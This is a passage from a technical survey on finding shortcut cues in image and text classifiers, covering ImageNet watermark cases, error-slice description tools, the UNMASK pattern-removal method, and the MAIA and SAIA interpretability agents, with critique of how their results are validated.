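A fairer comparison between backgrounds and objects would plant both at the same strength. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) does this in its UrbanCars dataset, although the dataset was made to test ways of removing shortcuts. Each picture shows a city or country car with a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of pictures, independently of each other. If a tool named the background more often than the object, the strength of the planted correlation could not be the reason. Researchers would still have to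 check how strongly the model relied on each cue.

### The stock-photo mark on Granny Smith apples

Two watermarks in ImageNet are difficult cases that nobody planted. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, found one of them while editing photographs to change a classifier's answer. Their program takes a photograph of, say, a bell pepper and makes limited changes to the pixels to raise the classifier's confidence in "Granny Smith" as much as possible. The changes show recognisable features of the new class only if the classifier has been trained to resist tiny, misleading changes to its input.

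The researchers identified the watermarks themselves, after the program's edited pictures repeatedly showed shapes that looked like text. Almost none of the Granny Smith training images contained ordinary text, so the researchers suspected watermarks and checked the images. They found watermarks on 90 of the 1,300, including 53 from the stock-photo company iStockphoto.

To test the idea, they added the iStockphoto mark to the test images. The table shows precision for Granny Smith, the share of "Granny Smith" answers that were right. The published percentages fit a test set with 30 Granny Smith pictures, which makes it possible to work out the number of wrong "Granny Smith" answers:

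| Network | Precision without mark | Precision with mark | Wrong answers without mark | Wrong answers with mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network used for the search | 61.1% | 43.8% | 14 | 27 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 90.3% | 53.2% | 3 | 22 |
| EfficientNet-B7 trained with extra data | 90.3% | 68.3% | 3 | 13 |

The drop in precision is large, but the mark added few wrong "Granny Smith" answers. ResNet-50 gave 19 more of them among nearly 30,000 pictures, if the other 999 classes also have 30 test pictures each. Its overall accuracy fell by 13.7 points, mostly for other reasons. Boreiko and colleagues explain that the mark's lines resemble features of classes such as bow, safety pin and reel. An overall drop in accuracy therefore wouldn't identify the apple shortcut.

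On the original test images, ResNet-50 missed only two of the 30 apples and wrongly labeled three other images "Granny Smith". Even if all five errors involved a watermark, five images are too few for a tool that describes errors to find a reliable cluster.

Captioning the training images wouldn't necessarily help either. The iStockphoto mark appears on 53 of 1,300 images, or 4.1%. Even if every caption mentioned the mark when it was present, "iStockphoto" would be at most 4.1 percentage points more frequent than in the rest of the collection, which is below SPELUNKA's default threshold of 5 points. Counting all watermarks together would give 6.9%, but that could pass the threshold only if the captions used a general word such as "watermark" and other classes contained few watermarks.

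Other shortcuts in ImageNet are much more visible in the training data. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found that 15% of the hummingbird images showed a bird feeder and another 15% showed part of one. Their method breaks the evidence for each class into components and shows a person the ten most promising ones, with a generated picture and five training images for each. They found 322 spurious features in 233 ImageNet classes. A person needed about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes, and a second person checked the features marked as spurious. Naming cues by hand is therefore practical even for a large dataset, once a tool has isolated them and illustrated them well.

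### The Chinese characters on cartons

Many training images in ImageNet's "carton" class have Chinese characters across the middle, naming carton factories or people to contact there. None of the carton images in the validation set have them. Li and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 correctly classified only 48% of these validation images, compared with 76% across all classes.

They then put a transparent Chinese watermark on every validation image. The network's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, while its overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. On average across the models they tested, accuracy on cartons rose by 26.7 points and overall accuracy fell by 10.7 points. The watermark was the word "shortcut" repeated three times and didn't name a factory, so the models were responding to the presence of the characters rather than their meaning.

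Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, tested whether other scripts have the same effect. They added random strings of Chinese, Latin or Hindi characters, or of digits, to 998 ImageNet pictures and measured how well each class score of 20 networks separated the marked pictures from the originals. Chinese characters had by far the strongest effect, and the affected classes included monitors, brooms, aprons and safes as well as cartons. The other scripts mainly raised the scores of classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a sensible clue. A tool that reported only "text" would therefore fail to distinguish the Chinese-character shortcut from a legitimate feature.

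Li and colleagues present the carton watermark as their own discovery, but Bykov and colleagues also credit *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019). That paper's method builds on Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups heat maps so that a person can examine a few typical patterns instead of thousands of pictures. An earlier paper, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), used SpRAy to find that a classifier relied on source tags in photographs of horses. SpRAy also pointed to an image-padding artefact that the researchers had missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand.

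Grouping heat maps helps because a single one can be unreliable. Casper and colleagues tested 16 heat-map methods on pictures containing a patch trigger, and only one method consistently located the trigger better than a simple edge detector. A mark that appears in the same place in many pictures produces a recurring pattern, which is easier to spot in a group.

In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) split each carton heat map into four parts, one of which mostly highlighted the watermark's characters. The strength of that part distinguished watermarked images from others with an AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best SpRAy cluster. They chose cartons because they already knew about the watermark, so the result, like MILAN's with the class names, concerns a known cue. A user still has to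 look at the highlighted area and name it.

None of the carton images in the validation set contain the characters, so Bias-to-Text could not find this shortcut from them, even with a perfect captioner. It would need training images or images with the characters added.

CLIP may also be bad at naming the watermark. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton images in LAION, a collection used to train some CLIP models. When they added their watermark to 50 validation images of cartons, the CLIP models they tested recognised six to eight more of them, a gain of 12 to 16 percentage points. A tool that uses CLIP to describe the watermark could therefore favour "carton" over "Chinese characters". This is unlikely to happen often with pictures of other things, since the watermark raised the average probability of "carton" across the whole validation set by at most 0.03 percentage points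 in these models.

A captioner can also fail by transcribing the characters too precisely. Suppose 20 training images carry the names of 20 different factories. If the captions reproduce the names, each name occurs only once, and a program that looks for recurring keywords will discard them all. The program can report the phrase "Chinese text" if it appears in all 20 captions.

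## Telling a shortcut the model uses from one that is only in the data

A clear phrase can fit every image a tool returns and still be wrong about the model. The cue it describes may be common among the errors shown but harmless in general. Testing the model on new examples that match the phrase can reveal this. The cue may also correlate with a label in the training data while the model ignores it. Detecting that requires changing the cue and checking whether the model's output changes.

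### How often people's descriptions are right

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked 15 computer science students to describe groups of a model's errors, then checked the descriptions on a new sample of photographs. The model was an ordinary network trained on COCO to list the objects in a scene, and the researchers planted no shortcuts.

The researchers chose five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, Domino and PlaneSpot each produced four groups of photographs, and the researchers made four more at random from the photographs in which the model had missed the object. Each participant saw 12 groups without knowing where they came from, looked at the top 20 images in each, and wrote one hypothesis about where the model does badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". Three participants reviewed each of the 60 groups,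 which gave 180 hypotheses.

To check a hypothesis, the researchers ranked photographs of the object by their CLIP similarity to the description, looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that really matched. They then computed

gap = (detection rate on typical photographs of the object) − (detection rate on matching photographs)

The typical photographs were the 100 closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". The researchers counted a hypothesis as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. They could check only 136 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs for the other 44.

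| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Images that fit the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

People reached correct conclusions more often with Domino than with random errors, and this was the only statistically significant difference in correctness. With Domino, they were still wrong about a quarter of the time. PlaneSpot had recovered more planted blindspots than Domino in COCO photographs, so how many planted blindspots a tool recovers may not predict how well people can describe the natural ones it finds.

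The percentages also depend on the choice of comparison photographs. The model found broccoli in 88% of the 100 typical photographs but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs, probably because CLIP favours clear, unobstructed views. A group with a 60% detection rate would therefore count as a weakness compared with the typical photographs, but as slightly better than average compared with the whole class. When Johnson and colleagues compared the matching photographs with the whole class, Domino's score fell to 53% and the score for random errors to 20%. When they also changed how they searched for matching photographs, the scores rose to 89% and 48%. Domino scored higher than random errors each time, but its 73% is not a fixed success rate.

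"Correct" here means only that the model does worse on the group. The model may miss broccoli on pizza because the pieces are small and half covered in cheese, in which case the pizza itself has no effect on the prediction.

### Why a group of errors can mislead

Johnson and colleagues found no sign that descriptions fitting nearly the whole group are more reliable than those fitting half of it. Among hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on Domino or PlaneSpot.

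These tools favour images that the model got wrong, which can explain this. Suppose a model finds the giraffe in 160 of 200 photographs that also show zebras, and that this 80% matches its rate for giraffes in general. A tool might return 20 of these photographs, including 15 misses. "Giraffes with zebras" then describes all 20, even though the model is no worse at finding giraffes in such photographs. The misses may share something less noticeable, such as the giraffe's distance from the camera.

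Users also disagreed about what they saw. All three participants wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three wrote different ones for 30%. A tool that outputs a single phrase per group does not show this ambiguity. Johnson and colleagues suggest showing users evidence against their hypothesis. In this example, that evidence would be the 160 photographs in which the model found a giraffe among zebras.

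*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) describes a way to automate part of this check with little work. The user lists possible cues in words, a program ranks the images by their similarity to each cue, and the user discards any cue for which the model is about equally accurate on the most and least similar images. This would remove the zebras from the list. But it could also discard a real shortcut if images with the cue are harder for some other reason and that difficulty cancels out the shortcut's effect on accuracy. When a cue is kept, its accuracy gap may be caused by something else that appears with it.

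### Removing a pattern from text

UNMASK, the tool by Ravuru and Srivastava, continues past this point and edits the cue out. It works on text, where a program can check whether a pattern is present:

1. Show GPT-4o small batches of training examples without their labels, and ask for surface patterns. For each pattern, GPT-4o also writes a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. Have another language model, Qwen3-32B, check the code against the description, then merge duplicates. On MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, this reduced 625 candidates to 172.
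3. Test whether each pattern is associated with each label in one part of the data, and correct for the number of tests.
4. Repeat the test on the remaining 30% of the data, discard associations that do not recur, and keep the ten best patterns.
5. Take examples that contain the pattern but have a different label from the one it suggests, and check whether the classifier predicts the suggested label unusually often.
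6. Have GPT-4o rewrite examples so that the pattern disappears and the correct label stays the same, then measure how much the classifier's probability for the suggested label falls.

Step 3 needs the correction because 172 patterns and three labels make 516 tests. If no pattern were really associated with any label, about 26 tests would pass at the usual 5% level by chance. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/516, and accepts the first k associations. This keeps the expected share of chance findings among the accepted associations below 5%.

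Code is easier to test than a phrase because anyone can run it on every example and get the same answer. Reading the code can also show that the description is misleading. One MNLI pattern is described as "contradictory absolute terms", but its code returns true when a word such as "never" or "nothing" appears in exactly one of the two sentences, which is close to a plain test for negation. But relying on code means UNMASK can't find a shortcut that nobody can write as a simple rule, such as a style or a topic.

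Steps 1 to 4 describe only the data. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran them on RewardBench2, a collection of answers that people had judged better or worse. In one part, preferred answers were more likely to contain the names of Harry Potter houses, with an odds ratio of 3.6. They attributed this to noise in that topic and did not test a model on it, so it would be wrong to report it as a shortcut that a model uses.

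### What the edits confirmed

On MNLI, all ten patterns passed the check in step 5 for both BERT and RoBERTa. Only the edits produced the difference between BERT's nine confirmed patterns and RoBERTa's six. The table shows seven of the ten. The fall is the average drop in BERT's probability for the suggested label, in percentage points, and the p-values come from one training run of each model:

| Pattern | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Fall | BERT | RoBERTa |
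|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | follows | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | confirmed | confirmed |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neither | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | confirmed | confirmed |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradicts | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | confirmed | confirmed |
| "Is", "are", "was" or "there", then "no" or "none" | contradicts | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | confirmed | rejected (p = 0.91) |
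| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | contradicts | 3.35 | 75 | 6.7 | confirmed | rejected (p = 0.10) |
| Opposite absolute words, such as "all" and "none" | contradicts | 8.05 | 47 | 10.1 | confirmed | rejected (p = 0.17) |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | contradicts | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | rejected (p = 0.11) | rejected (p = 0.14) |

Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last pattern, which has the highest odds ratio, as proof that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this pattern is a poor example because BERT may well use it. BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points, more than for two of the patterns that the tool confirmed, and with only 27 edited pairs, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. The "no" or "none" pattern is a better example, because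 RoBERTa's output hardly changed when GPT-4o removed it from 78 pairs.

Several of the nine confirmed patterns reflect the same shortcut. Three of the ten patterns measure shared words and six involve negation or other absolute words, so the list contains only about three distinct cues, and both models use all three. When several patterns occurred in the same pair, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured fall is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes.

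In one training run on CivilComments, the collection of online comments, the interjection pattern lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24.3 points under joint removal, and the tool counted it as a shortcut. But the effect was no longer significant when GPT-4o removed only the interjections.

Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had established which surface patterns each one uses. None of their experiments includes a planted shortcut. Recovering known biases is a reasonable first test, but GPT-4o may have proposed them from memory, even without seeing the labels. An arbitrary planted pattern, such as an extra comma in a fixed place, would rule this out and give the edits an exact target.

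### Agents that test their own hypotheses

For images, some researchers let a language model run the experiments. Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced one such system, MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent), in 2024. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes MAIA as a vision-language model that receives a question, such as what a certain neuron encodes, chooses from a set of tools, and forms and tests hypotheses over several rounds before it answers.

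Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, extended this design. Their agent, SAIA, has to find out which features of a picture raise or lower a classifier's score for a target such as "vase":

1. Look at the ImageNet photographs to which the classifier gives the highest scores for "vase".
2. Propose attributes that may matter, such as flowers in the vase.
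3. Generate new pictures or edit existing ones to vary an attribute, and compare the scores.
4. Settle on a description.
5. Have a separate language model write prompts for ten pictures of vases with the attribute and ten without it, then generate the pictures and score them.
6. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, work out what the high-scoring pictures have in common and start again.

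MAIA can also run experiments like those in step 3, but it stops at step 4. SAIA may take up to ten rounds but usually needs two to four. The agent in these experiments was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, so a current model would probably do better.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 object detectors built to depend on attributes such as colour, material, setting, or the age or gender of a person in the picture. They assembled each detector from existing networks. In the bird detector that depends on beaches, one network detects birds and another detects beaches. If the networks detect both, the detector outputs the bird network's full score. If they detect a bird but no beach, it outputs a reduced score.

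A parameter α sets the strength of the dependence. The paper says the detector multiplies the score by α, but also that a higher α means a stronger dependence. These statements are consistent only if the multiplier is actually 1 − α. A bird that scores 0.8 on a beach would then score 0.08 elsewhere at α = 0.9, and 0.4 at α = 0.5.

With these detectors, the experimenters know the planted rule exactly and need no training data. But no network has learned the dependence, so the benchmark can't test how well an agent finds one weak learned preference among the many in a real model. SAIA's instructions also give it some help by naming setting and demographics as kinds of bias to consider. One of their two examples is a classifier that prefers surfboards on a beach, a setting that several of the benchmark's detectors also depend on.

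### How well the agents did

The main measure is how well a description predicts the detector's behaviour. A language model turns the description into ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low, and the description is scored by the share of pictures that do as predicted. SAIA's average rose over the rounds and ended above that of MAIA and of a version that takes the best of ten MAIA-style runs. SAIA's average was lower for weaker dependences. When the dependence was strong, GPT-4 judged SAIA's description closer to the true rule than a rival's about 60% of the time, a modest lead over the 50% that would mean no preference.

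Neither measure gives the share of the 130 rules that SAIA named correctly. SAIA uses nearly the same prediction test to decide when to stop, so it partly selects its answers by the measure later used to score them. The best-of-ten version selects its answer the same way, which makes that comparison fairer.

SAIA did worse on detectors whose dependence ran against a stereotype, such as an apron detector that gives higher scores to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's priors limit the hypotheses it proposes. Experiments can rule out an agent's wrong hypotheses, but they can't confirm the right one unless the agent proposes it.

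Ten further detectors depended on two attributes each. Five gave a full score only if both were present, and five if at least one was. Each cell below shows how many of the five detectors fell into that outcome:

| Rule and agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both required, MAIA | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Both required, SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Either sufficient, MAIA | 3 | 2 | 0 |
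| Either sufficient, SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA did badly on the "either" detectors because it stopped after finding one attribute. That can explain only one of the four failures, because SAIA found neither attribute in the other three.

A more basic problem is that changing one cue at a time can miss both cues when either is enough for a high score. For example, one detector gives benches a full score if they are wooden or on a beach. If a wooden bench is on a beach, changing the wood to metal doesn't change the score, and neither does moving the wooden bench to a city. Each test suggests that the changed attribute doesn't matter, and only changing both together would show that the detector depends on them. SAIA's report that this detector preferred traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings was plausible but wrong.

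If two shortcuts point to the same label, a trained network could keep its prediction when one is edited out, even if it uses both. An edit that has no effect is therefore weaker evidence about whether the network uses a shortcut than an edit that changes the prediction.

### When an edit changes more than the cue

The main objection to these experiments is that an edit seldom changes only the cue. An image generator that moves a teacher out of a classroom may also change her clothes and pose, and removing "never" from a sentence may slightly change its meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their edits cannot hold every other property of a text fixed.

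The pattern's code checks that the pattern is gone from the edited text, and Qwen3-32B labels that text without seeing the original label. A person reviewed 100 of the accepted edits and found that 98 had removed the pattern and 94 had kept the label.

For sentence pairs, however, only 45 of 50 kept the label. The other five were borderline, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If a tenth of the edited contradictions had stopped being contradictions, a model without any shortcut would lower its average probability of "contradicts" by up to 10 points. The drops measured on BERT were 7 to 15 points, so changes in meaning could explain a good part of some of them.

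BERT and RoBERTa received the same edits. If removing "no" or "none" had changed the meaning, it should have affected RoBERTa, the more accurate model, but it had little effect. BERT's fall of 6.8 points on those pairs is therefore good evidence of a shortcut. For the six patterns that affected both models, the comparison can't rule out a change in meaning.

In another check, on sentiment classification, GPT-4o removed words such as "terrible" from negative reviews and positive words from positive reviews, while preserving the sentiment. None of the 13 patterns with enough examples had a significant effect, and the average fall was 0.3 points on one dataset and 0.7 on the other. Rewriting a text evidently doesn't disturb BERT's predictions by itself. But this is only partly reassuring, because swapping one negative word for another is easier than removing a negation from a contradiction.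 A closer comparison would be a placebo edit, in which GPT-4o rewrites an equally large part of the same sentence pair but leaves the negation in place.

An image generator may have biases of its own. Li and colleagues noticed that theirs almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. To see whether this could mislead SAIA, they used a tie detector that depends on the presence of a man and varied how often the generator drew men. SAIA identified the dependence at every ratio they tried, but it needed more rounds when the generator was biased towards men. In another test, they replaced half of SAIA's prompts with empty ones, which produced pictures unrelated to the experiment. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of these cases.

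They also checked some of SAIA's findings about existing models on real photographs. The table gives the average scores with and without the reported cue:

| Model and target | Reported cue | Generated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | seen from behind or at an angle | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
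| YOLOv8, pedestrian | crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The effect went in the same direction each time, so the findings are unlikely to be quirks of the image generator. But the effect's size varied widely, and the original problem returns with real photographs. Pedestrians on a crosswalk may be closer to the camera than other pedestrians, and how large they appear could alone explain much of the gap between 0.49 and 0.07. Pasting the same pedestrian onto different streets would be a better test.

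Experimenters can use a control model to measure the accidental effects of an edit. If they plant sofas as a shortcut for cats, they can use an image editor to remove the sofas from photographs, then test both the planted model and a control model that ignores sofas on the edited images. Any shift in the control model's predictions comes from something else that the editor changed. If the planted model's probability of "cat" falls by 30 points and the control model's by 12, only about 18 points are evidence of the shortcut. Nobody has such a control for a natural shortcut, but an editor that barely affects the control model in planted tests is easier to trust when testing natural shortcuts.
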